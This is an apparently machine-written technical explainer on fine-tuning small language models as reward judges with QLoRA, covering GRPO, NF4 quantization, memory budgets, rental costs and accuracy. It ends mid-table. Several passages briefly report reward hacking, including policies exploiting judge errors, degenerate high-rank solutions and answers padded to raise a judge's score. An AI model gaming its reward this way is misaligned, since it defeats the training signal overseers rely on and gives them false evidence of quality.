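# Training small language models as reward judges with QLoRA on a single GPU node

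## What verifiers, judges and reward models do

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes several outputs for a prompt. A *verifier* scores each output, and an update to the policy's weights makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A verifier is anything that checks an output and returns a score, whether it is a short program or another trained model. A program can usually grade arithmetic or code, but not a medical explanation or a summary. For those, a common solution is to fine-tune a second, smaller language model as a *judge*, which scores or compares outputs. QLoRA makes this fine-tuning feasible on a single machine by training a small add-on to a compressed copy of the model.

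A *reward model* is a judge whose score is used to train a policy. Traditionally, a reward model outputs only a single number, but the terms are now used more loosely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses "LLM-judge" for both single-number models and models that write out a verdict.

Training a policy requires many scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its R1 reasoning models, reports a run of 10,400 training steps with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, or about 5.3 million graded outputs. Runs on small machines need fewer. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters (8B) on roughly 96,000 outputs per run. Grading that many by hand, at one minute each, would take a person 1,600 hours.

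### Where the score comes from

The reward source that needs the least compute is a program that compares a final answer with a reference or runs submitted code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for this setup, in which a deterministic function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct output and 0 for any other.

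Programs of this type rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject a fair number of right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers for mathematics, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. The answers a checker accepted were correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder problem set, because hand-written rules cannot cover every equivalent form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". The rejection rate also rose with the strength of the model that wrote the answers, which is a problem when the checker is used to train stronger models. Such programs also cannot grade tasks that have no reference answer to compare against.

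A trained judge can cover those tasks. It takes the prompt and the output, often with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and returns a number, a verdict, or a preference between two outputs. It can also supplement a program. Huang and colleagues used a 1.5B model to re-examine only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. A 7B policy trained this way peaked at an average of 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

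A policy can learn to raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward, such as a judge's mistakes, instead of doing the task better. This is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of R1's reasoning training for this reason, but it did train one on 66,000 preference pairs to score general helpfulness.

The third source is people and the strongest available models, which are also the usual standard for measuring the other two. A human panel or stronger judge used as that standard is called the *gold evaluator*. Gold evaluators are expensive. Plesner and colleagues compared the cost of grading answers on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts with expert rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, their main gold evaluator, cost $133.20 per 1,000 graded answers, while the open-weight Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45. Over 96,000 outputs, that is about $12,800 against $43. The grading protocols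 differed, since Opus graded one criterion per call with more reasoning, while Gemma graded up to three. But on the same protocol Opus used only 1.44 times as many tokens, so most of the gap comes from the price per token. On the researchers' own hardware, Gemma needed about half a second of one H100 GPU per output, or roughly 14 GPU-hours for the whole run.

Gold evaluators make errors too. Human graders disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier grades, and frontier models have biases. Plesner and colleagues asked two experts in rubric data to review 50 of Opus's verdicts, and neither found a mistake. But 50 verdicts is a small sample, and it cannot rule out errors that appear only after a policy starts producing unusual answers.

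### Two training loops

"Learning from verifiers" can mean either of two things, and they are easy to mix up because the same algorithm can drive both.

In the first loop, the judge is the model being trained. Each training example contains a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label for the better one. The judge writes some reasoning and then a verdict, A or B. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant reward as 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. A program can check whether they match, so training a judge this way is a case of RLVR, even when the responses are essays that no program could grade.

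In the second loop, the judge's weights stay fixed and the policy learns without labels. The policy writes new outputs, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a project to build a model for Indian languages, ran both loops in sequence. The team first trained a 26B judge that compares two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports results for what is evidently the same judge. It was trained on 262,834 judging examples, with each pair shown in both orders so that position could not decide the verdict. It scored 88.3 on JudgeBench and 90.8 on RM-Bench, two public tests for judges, slightly ahead of a 235B reference judge at 87.4 and 87.3. The team then froze the judge and trained the policy against it. They had compared the judge with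 labels from other models but had not checked it against the preferences of people who speak the languages, and this weakness carried over into the second loop.

The loops also have different tests of success. The first is tested by agreement with held-out labels, and the second by whether the policy improves according to a gold evaluator. Doing well on one test does not guarantee doing well on the other. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that more accurate judgments did not necessarily produce better policies, and Plesner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

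### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of these studies use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well an output will score. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and measures each one against the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

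Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and Aᵢ is its *advantage*. The update makes every token of an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clip limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and there is usually a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy.

If four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every numerator is zero and the group contributes no reward signal. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and that the convention for the standard deviation also matters. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G changes the advantages in the first example to ±0.87.

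Under this formula, scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 produce almost exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. A judge that adds a little random noise to four equally good answers therefore pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction as strongly as a real difference in quality would, whereas a judge that overscores every answer by the same amount does no harm. Training depends on how the judge orders and spaces the outputs within a group, which ordinary accuracy figures do not measure directly.

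A judge can also have the opposite problem and give different responses the same score. Zhang and colleagues trained 1.5B and 1.7B policies against judges of 3B and 20B, and compared true/false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and led to the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. They did better in seven of eight comparisons with the 20B judge but had no advantage with the 3B judge. Finer scores therefore seem to help mainly when the judge is good enough to use them.

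GRPO accepts any list of numbers as rewards, so the verifier doesn't have to be a program. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeekMath among RLVR systems, but DeepSeekMath's scores came from a reward model trained from a 7B base model.

### A cheap run with a program as the verifier

Such a run can cost little without a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026), Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each training question required two to four linked facts, so the model had to search more than once before answering. One pass through the data covered 19,968 questions with five attempts each, or about 100,000 scored outputs. It ran on one machine with four GPUs and cost $120 to $140 in rented compute.

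The team varied only the reward. One version gave 1 for a word-for-word match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Another used token-F1, which measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of word precision and word recall. If the reference is "New York City" and the model answers "New York", exact match gives 0 and token-F1 gives 0.8. The last version added a floor of 0.1 for an answer in the right format with no overlap. The team ran each version with three random seeds and evaluated it on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. The untrained model's exact-match rate, averaged over the benchmarks, was 0.092.

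| Reward | Average exact match after up to 180 steps | Range over three seeds | Attempts that never produced a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.271 | 0.249–0.301 | 22.8% |
| Word overlap | 0.305 | 0.283–0.318 | 12.7% |
| Word overlap with format floor | 0.307 | 0.292–0.322 | 5.0% |

All nine runs roughly tripled the starting score, and the best reached 0.352 after a full pass through the data. Oddly, the exact-match reward produced the lowest exact-match score. The last column, which covers the four benchmarks of multi-step questions, suggests where the loss arose. The exact-match policy was the most accurate of the three on attempts that finished after two searches, but it failed to finish far more often than the other two.

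Jayadas and colleagues suspect that ties within groups are the cause. Early in training, only about 4.5% of attempts matched exactly. If five attempts at a question each succeed independently at that rate, all five fail 79% of the time, and the group contributes nothing to training. The true share is higher because questions differ in difficulty. Partial credit breaks some of these ties by giving failed attempts different rewards. With 16 attempts per question, the same calculation gives 48%, so a larger group might have helped as much as partial credit. The team did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

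The ranking deserves some caution because it rests on one model, one training set and three seeds, and the team picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions it reported results on. When each seed ran to its own full length, exact match came last on two of the three seeds. Jayadas and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite in models of 3B and above, where a plain word-overlap reward led the policy to stop giving answers. The evidence that a 0.8B model can learn this task on four GPUs is much stronger than the evidence about which reward is best.

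The runs also show why a rising reward is weak evidence that answers are improving, even when the verifier is a program. On one seed, the version with the format floor had the highest peak training reward of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%, because the floor rewarded wrong answers that were well formatted.

### What counts as small

A "small" judge has roughly 0.5B to 30B parameters. xVerify-0.5B, one of the ready-made answer checkers that Huang and colleagues tested, is near the bottom of that range. The 26B judge for Indian languages is near the top, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only 4B of its parameters at a time.

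A single modest node is one machine with one to eight GPUs. Plesner and colleagues used four GPUs per node for their 1.7B and 4B policies and six for the 8B. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used one or a few GPUs throughout, on machines with 40 GB A100s and 80 GB H100s. Such a machine can run any judge in this range. *Full fine-tuning*, which updates every weight, takes several times more memory than running the judge, and a single node runs out of memory towards the top of the range.

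## How QLoRA fits a judge on one GPU

Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory because the GPU stores several numbers for every weight it updates. With Adam, the usual optimizer, these take about 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight in 16-bit form, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise 32-bit copy, and 8 for two running averages that set the size of each update. For an 8B model that comes to 128 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. QLoRA avoids most of this by storing the model's weights in about 4 bits each instead of 16 and training only a small adapter.

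### The adapter

The adapter is the LoRA part of QLoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A language model consists mostly of large weight matrices, each of which multiplies an input x. LoRA freezes every such matrix W and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, A and B:

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The method rests on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task requires only a low-rank change to its weights.

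A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves the same as the original. Only B changes on the first step, because A's gradient is multiplied by B, which is still zero. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would always be zero and neither matrix would train.

The constant α scales the correction. Hu and colleagues fixed it at the first rank they tried, since changing α under Adam has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Dividing α by the rank r lets people change the rank without retuning everything else. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that dividing by r shrinks the updates too much at high ranks, and divides by the square root of r instead.

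LoRA saves much more memory than computation. The backward pass skips only the gradients of the frozen weights. It must still carry the error signal through every frozen matrix to reach the adapters in earlier layers. On the 175B GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and raised throughput from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per GPU.

### Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits

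With LoRA alone, an 8B model still needs 16 GB for its frozen weights. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to about a quarter by storing the weights in a format called 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero. NF4 therefore takes its levels from the quantiles of a normal distribution, scaled to run from −1 to 1, so that each level should represent about the same number of weights. Rounded to three decimals, the levels are:

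−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

The 16 quantization levels are less than 0.1 apart near zero, where most weights lie, and about 0.3 apart at the ends. One level is exactly zero, which leaves seven negative levels and eight positive ones. Dettmers and colleagues tested the assumption that the weights of a 7B model follow a bell curve, and rejected normality for 7.5% of its units, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

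To use these levels, QLoRA splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and divides every weight by the largest absolute value in its block. If that value is 0.08, a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.1625, which rounds to the level 0.161 and decodes to 0.0129. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.625, which rounds to 0.563 and decodes to 0.045, an error of 10%. Small blocks limit how many weights an outlier affects. If this block also contained a weight of 0.8, the 0.013 would become 0.016 and round to zero, but the other blocks would be unaffected.

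Each block of 64 weights needs its own 32-bit scaling constant, which adds 0.5 bits per weight, or 12.5% on top of the 4-bit weights. *Double quantization* also quantizes these constants, storing them in 8 bits, in groups of 256 that share one 32-bit constant. This cuts the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, for a total of about 4.13 bits.

NF4 is only a storage format. When a layer runs, the GPU looks up the levels, multiplies them by the scaling constants to recover W in 16 bits, uses W in the layer's matrix multiplication, and discards the 16-bit copy. It does the same in the backward pass. A and B stay in 16 bits, and only they receive weight gradients. The rounding error in W is fixed before training starts, so the adapter trains with that error present. The next section covers how much this reduces accuracy.

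QLoRA also pages the optimizer's running averages. If a long sequence is about to exhaust the GPU's memory, NVIDIA's unified memory moves the averages to the computer's main memory and brings them back for the update. Dettmers and colleagues needed paging to train a 33B model on a 24 GB card. They found no slowdown for a 65B model at a batch size of 16, but did not measure how much training slows when long sequences trigger a lot of paging. The method has changed little since. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses all of these parts and keeps the running averages in 8 bits.

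### The memory for an 8B judge

A judge with the layout of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, an internal width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its input embeddings and output layer, about 1.05 billion weights together, normally stay in 16 bits and take 2.1 GB. The remaining 7 billion weights take 3.6 GB at 4.13 bits each, for a total of 5.7 GB. Storing every weight at 4.13 bits would take 4.1 GB.

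Rank-16 adapters on every matrix inside the layers together have 42 million weights, about 0.5% of the model. Even at the full 16 bytes per weight, they need only 0.7 GB of memory.

The rest goes to activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. *Gradient checkpointing* reduces the memory they take by keeping only the input to each layer and recomputing everything else when the backward pass reaches that layer. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, enough for a prompt and two fairly long responses, the layer inputs take 1.1 GB and recomputing one layer takes about 0.7 GB. The largest item is the model's scores for every vocabulary entry at every position, which take 4.2 GB in 32-bit form, including their gradients.

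| Estimated memory for an 8B judge | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit base | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 5.7 GB |
| Adapter, gradients and optimizer state | 112 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Activations, one 4,096-token sequence | 6 GB | 6 GB | 6 GB |
| Total | 134 GB | 22.7 GB | 12.4 GB |

Software overhead adds another gigabyte or two, so QLoRA fits comfortably on a 24 GB card and barely fits on a 16 GB one. A judge that outputs a single number needs no vocabulary scores, which lowers the total to about 8 GB. Training on four sequences at once raises memory use from 12.4 GB to about 30 GB.

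The rank barely affects these totals. Dettmers and colleagues found the same with a 7B model, whose adapter took 26 MB next to 5,048 MB for the 4-bit base. Without checkpointing, the gradients passed between layers took 567 MB for a single sequence. If memory runs out, it is therefore better to shorten the sequences or reduce the batch size before lowering the rank.

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its weights, not just the active ones. Verma gives about 62 GB for a 30B model of this kind in 16 bits and about 18 GB in 4 bits. Loading the model is harder than running it, because the usual library converts the 16-bit weights on the fly and temporarily needs about 80 GB of disk and main memory.

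QLoRA saves memory but slows training, since the GPU has to decode the weights repeatedly. Rathor and Azzam (2026), in *How Small Can You Go?*, fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on a 16 GB T4 card. LoRA took 195 seconds and used 1.59 GB, while QLoRA with NF4 took 442 seconds and used 0.60 GB. Storing the weights in 4 bits cannot explain all of the 0.99 GB saving, because they fill only about 0.12 GB in 16 bits. The rest may come from gradient checkpointing, which the common software switches on by default when it prepares a 4-bit model. That would also account for part of the slowdown.

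### Sharing the node with a policy

Training a policy against the finished judge takes more memory than training the judge did. Memory must hold the judge, the trainer's copy of the policy, and often a second copy in a separate sampling engine for fast generation. The sampling engine also keeps a *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one.

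The cache can be larger than the models. In the 8B layout above, each token takes 131 KB, so 64 simultaneous outputs of 4,096 tokens fill 34 GB. Adding three 16-bit copies of an 8B model at 16 GB each, plus the policy's adapter and training activations, brings the total to about 89 GB. That is too much for one H100, even without a cache for the judge.

Adapters avoid this problem if the policy and the judge share a base model. The GPU can then hold one copy of the base and two adapters, applying the policy's adapter to write outputs and the judge's adapter to score them. With both adapters switched off, the base can serve as the fixed reference for GRPO's drift penalty, provided the policy's training started from that base. The judge's adapter takes only 84 MB at 16-bit precision. Hu and colleagues calculated a similar saving for GPT-3, where 100 adapted versions would take 354 GB with LoRA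 and about 35 TB as full copies.

Generation and training can also alternate, so the cache and the training activations are never in memory at the same time. Memory use then peaks during generation, at about 51 GB with a 16-bit base model or 41 GB with a 4-bit one. If that is still too much, the engine can generate fewer outputs at once, which shrinks the cache but slows the run.

Keeping the adapters separate makes generation a little slower. *QeRL* (2025) found that raising the rank from 16 to 64 slowed a 16-bit 7B model by 6%. Adding BA into W permanently avoids the extra work, but then the other adapter can no longer use the original base.

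If the judge and the policy have different base models, they can still share a GPU by taking turns. Moving 16 GB of idle weights to main memory takes about a second, which is negligible when a training step lasts minutes. Verma recommends the setting that does this in vLLM, a widely used sampling engine. Another setting deletes the idle weights, which frees more memory, but a bug could make the engine produce gibberish after reloading them. Verma also describes crashes when vLLM reserved 80% of the GPU's memory. The crashes stopped when it reserved 60%, which left enough memory for the trainer.

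On a node with several GPUs, the judge can run on its own GPU. Verma used this layout for distillation, with two GPUs running a teacher that scored outputs and two training the student. This avoids constantly loading and unloading models, but the judge's GPUs may sit idle while the policy updates. If a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU can hold a slice of it. Truongcao (2026) combined such sharding with QLoRA and GRPO in *Efficient large language model reinforcement learning fine-tuning on single-node multi-GPU setups*. An 8B judge in 4 bits does not need sharding, so each GPU can hold a full copy and work on different examples.

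### When the judge costs as much as the policy

The GPU time a judge needs depends heavily on how much it writes. A judge that returns a single number reads the prompt and the output once, and a GPU can process all of those tokens in parallel. A judge that writes out its reasoning has to generate tokens one after another, as the policy does. If it is the same size as the policy and writes about as much, it roughly doubles the GPU time needed for generation.

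Generation already takes 60–80% of the time in each training step, according to Verma, so a judge that doubled it would make each step 60–80% longer. A judge that grades a rubric one criterion at a time could add several times that much time. Sharing a base model saves memory but doesn't reduce the added time, since the GPU still has to generate every token.

### A faster 4-bit format

NF4 slows generation because the GPU has to decode the weights through a lookup table for every new token. *QeRL* reports that QLoRA ran GRPO at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of LoRA on a 16-bit base.

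*QeRL* uses NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from NVIDIA. Each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, and one 32-bit factor covers the whole matrix. NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per weight, slightly more than NF4, so a 7B model takes 5.9 GB instead of 5.7 GB. But GPUs can decode NVFP4 much faster. *QeRL* uses a program called Marlin to multiply 4-bit weights by 16-bit inputs directly, so the GPU reads about a quarter as much data from memory for each token as it would with 16-bit weights. *QeRL* also uses the same copy of the 4-bit weights for sampling and training.

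*QeRL* also adds random noise to the model during training, on the theory that it helps the policy explore. The added noise starts at zero, leaving only the rounding error, then jumps to a set level and decays exponentially. *QeRL* merges the noise into each layer's existing normalization weights, so it needs no extra parameters and can still use the fast multiplication.

The speed gains depend on model size. In the main comparison, *QeRL* trained a 7B model 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit LoRA, with the largest gain at the smallest batch. In an appendix, the same model trained only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast, and a 3B model showed almost no speedup. For a small policy, then, NVFP4 mainly saves memory.

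The memory saving makes it possible to train a 32B model on one H100. The weights take 62.3 GB in 16 bits, and LoRA ran out of memory. In NVFP4 they take 20.7 GB, and GRPO steps took 10.6 seconds at a batch size of 2 and 12.2 seconds at 8. These times are averages over the first 30 steps of timing tests, when outputs are still fairly short. The team used eight H100s to train the models it evaluated. If the batch size counts outputs, training on 96,000 outputs at a batch size of 8 would take about 41 hours on one H100, and more as the outputs got longer.

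Verma could not get the same benefit from NVFP4 on an H100. Verma reported in July 2026 that vLLM's NVFP4 code runs only on Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, and that on an H100 vLLM expands the weights to 16 bits as it loads them. A 32B model then takes 64 GB, so Verma used NF4 instead. However, *QeRL* measured a doubling of throughput on an H100 at 32B, which would be hard to explain if the weights had expanded, so the two projects probably used different versions or code paths. Anyone planning to rely on NVFP4 should check memory use after the model loads to see whether the weights have expanded. The same check would reveal another problem Verma describes, in which vLLM cannot read a 4-bit NF4 file and loads the model in 16 bits without warning.

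### Time and rental cost

Verma estimates that training a 4B policy on mathematics problems for roughly 300 GRPO steps takes about 28 hours on one H100, or about five and a half minutes per step. Verma calls the estimate an order-of-magnitude planning figure.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At those prices, the run costs $77 to $99. Verma advises adding 20–30% for failed runs, which raises the total to roughly $92 to $128.

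That run used a program as its verifier. Suppose it had instead used a judge model that was the same size as the policy, wrote as much text, and took turns with it on the same GPU. The run would then take about 45 to 50 hours instead of 28 and cost $123 to $178, not counting failed runs. A judge that wrote less would add less time and cost. Plesner and colleagues' Gemma judge needed 14 GPU-hours to judge 96,000 outputs, which would cost $38 to $49 at these rates, about the same as the $43 it would cost through its commercial API.

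Evaluation can take more time than people expect. Verma reports that, for a search agent that takes several turns per question, a full validation pass took about 68 minutes, while a training step took about 50 seconds. Validating too often made the run 40–70% longer.

Training the judge can be much cheaper than the policy run, as long as the judge learns from fixed examples and does not have to generate text. Suppose it trains on 30,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each. With checkpointing, each token takes about six operations per weight, so an 8B judge needs roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 running at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed would finish in about three hours, for around $10. Even if dequantizing the 4-bit weights doubled the time and cost, training the judge would still be far cheaper than the policy run. Training it with GRPO loses most of this advantage, because the judge must generate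 several verdicts for every example.

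## What is lost by training an adapter on a quantized model

QLoRA could produce a less accurate judge than full fine-tuning because the adapter restricts how the weights can change and the 4-bit base contains rounding errors. Most of the evidence suggests that a well-tuned adapter lowers accuracy little or not at all, and that storing the base in NF4 lowers it by between zero and about three percentage points. A badly chosen learning rate can lower accuracy more than either.

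### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. John Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning. They tried LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each setup. They measured log loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to each correct token and is less noisy than grades on sampled answers.

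With high-rank adapters, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as in full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed that curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but each further improvement took more steps.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a sweep over 14 models). The team has no full explanation for this ratio, but suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs shorter than roughly 100 steps. The best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, because LoRA divides its correction by the rank.

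The choice of which matrices to adapt also mattered. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and larger feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapters on the attention matrices alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, rank-256 attention adapters did worse than rank-128 feed-forward adapters, although both had about 0.25 billion weights. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further.

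LoRA also performed worse than full fine-tuning with large batches. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap grew with the batch size, and a higher rank did not help. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so this limitation is easy to avoid.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so few weights

Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning when Thinking Machines Lab trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers to problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports that the training reward of a 3B model at rank 1 followed the full fine-tuning curve over 500 steps, but it gives no accuracy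 on held-out problems.

Schulman and colleagues explain this by counting bits. In methods such as GRPO, the update for an output is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. That gradient doesn't depend on the reward, so all the information about the reward in the update comes from the advantage. If an output is graded only as right or wrong, that is at most about one bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 outputs each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, nearly ten times the number of bits.

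Earlier research cited in the same work found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, which would give the rank-1 adapter a capacity of about 6 million bits. By this count, DeepSeek's run of 5.3 million graded outputs would fit. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce that run, but did not test this.

The argument assumes one binary reward at the end of each output. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 could supply up to 3.5 bits per output, or 1.1 million bits in the MATH example, which would still fit. A reward for every token could supply far more. A binary reward supplies at most one bit, and only about 0.26 bits when 4.5% of attempts succeed, as in the early search-agent training described above.

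A more serious limitation is that training may not find a solution even when the adapter has room for it. The figure of 2 bits per weight comes from long training on synthetic data and doesn't measure how quickly an adapter learns. Rank 1 could be enough by this argument, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

### How much a judge has to learn

The amount of information a judge must learn depends on its labels. Suppose it trains on 30,000 pairs of responses. If each label only names the better response, the labels contain at most 30,000 bits, which any adapter could hold. If each label also includes a 300-token critique for the judge to reproduce, the critiques add about 9 million bits, at the rate of roughly 1 bit per token that Thinking Machines Lab gives as typical for language data. That is more than the estimated 6 million bits a rank-1 adapter can hold, but far less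 than the 84 million a rank-16 adapter can hold.

A judge trained on written critiques is therefore closer to the supervised experiments, where low ranks ran out of capacity, than to the reinforcement learning ones. Memorizing every critique would take the full 9 million bits, so learning to judge well should take less. Preference labels are as sparse as rewards, but training on them is still supervised because each label gives the correct answer, and the judge does not have to find it by sampling verdicts. A judge trained with GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict, belongs with the reinforcement learning results.

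### Where LoRA fell short

Other experiments have been less favourable to LoRA. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu et al., 2025) compared more than a dozen methods on a 1.5B reasoning model and six mathematics benchmarks. Full fine-tuning raised the average score from 40.5% to 44.9%, while rank-32 LoRA reached 42.5% and rank-1 LoRA stayed at 40.5%. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, scored highest at 46.6%.

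Yin and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that people should stop using standard LoRA for RLVR. They used the same learning rate for every method, which probably put either LoRA or full fine-tuning at a disadvantage if their best rates differ tenfold. LoRA's score varied from 40.5% to 42.5% depending on the version of GRPO. They call that difference insignificant, yet it is almost as large as LoRA's 2.4-point deficit. On a 7B model, LoRA scored 54.8% and DoRA 55.0%, but they did not run full fine-tuning for comparison.

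The published averages also don't match the plain means of the six benchmark scores, which are 36.6% for both the untrained model and rank-32 LoRA, 38.8% for full fine-tuning and 40.6% for DoRA. The plain means keep the same order, but LoRA no longer shows an improvement over the untrained model. The result is a good reason to be wary of rank 1, especially since rank 16 needs little extra memory.

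High ranks may make reinforcement learning unstable. *Structure Over Scale* (ICML 2026) reports that raising LoRA's rank past a threshold caused GRPO training to collapse permanently at moderate batch sizes. It explains that with high-rank adapters, the policy can earn rewards through degenerate solutions that bypass coherent reasoning. Adapters with a more constrained structure beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning while training less than 0.6% as many weights.

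A poorly scaled learning rate could also make high ranks collapse. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) showed that how the best rate changes with rank depends on the multiplier in front of BA. With a constant multiplier, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it. Dividing BA by the rank makes the best rate independent of rank, but in the paper's experiments, rates slightly above the best one then made training diverge. An experiment therefore has to tune the learning rate at each rank to isolate the effect of rank.

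The number format is another possible cause of collapse. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) trained a 1.5B model with rank-32 LoRA in two 16-bit formats. The BF16 run, which used the more common format, collapsed after about 600 steps, while the FP16 run stayed stable. BF16 covers a wider range of values than FP16 but rounds more coarsely, so the probabilities that the sampling engine and the trainer compute for the same output differ more.

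Full fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. Verma trained a 14B model with GRPO and tested it on the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME 2024. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 22.2% after full fine-tuning, but was 46.7% after training with LoRA on an NF4 base. Full fine-tuning ran for 200 steps and LoRA for 100, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adapter.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for a 4B policy that learned from judges' rewards on medical questions. When the reward combined two judges, LoRA scored 0.295 on HealthBench and full fine-tuning scored 0.330. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the scores were 0.295 and 0.296, and the LoRA policy's answers were less than half as long. LoRA seems to have limited how much the policy padded its answers to raise the judge's score.

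### Direct tests on judges

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on reward models of three sizes from Google's PaLM 2 family, with adapters on the attention matrices only. The table shows accuracy on held-out labels for the smallest and largest sizes.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Phone control |
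|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, full fine-tuning | 73.4% | 80.2% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
| Smallest, LoRA at rank 4 or 8 | 72.5% | 77.8–79.3% | 73.2% | 85.8–87.1% |
| Largest, full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Largest, LoRA, mean of ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16 | 77.2% | 81.5% | 77.8% | 91.6% |

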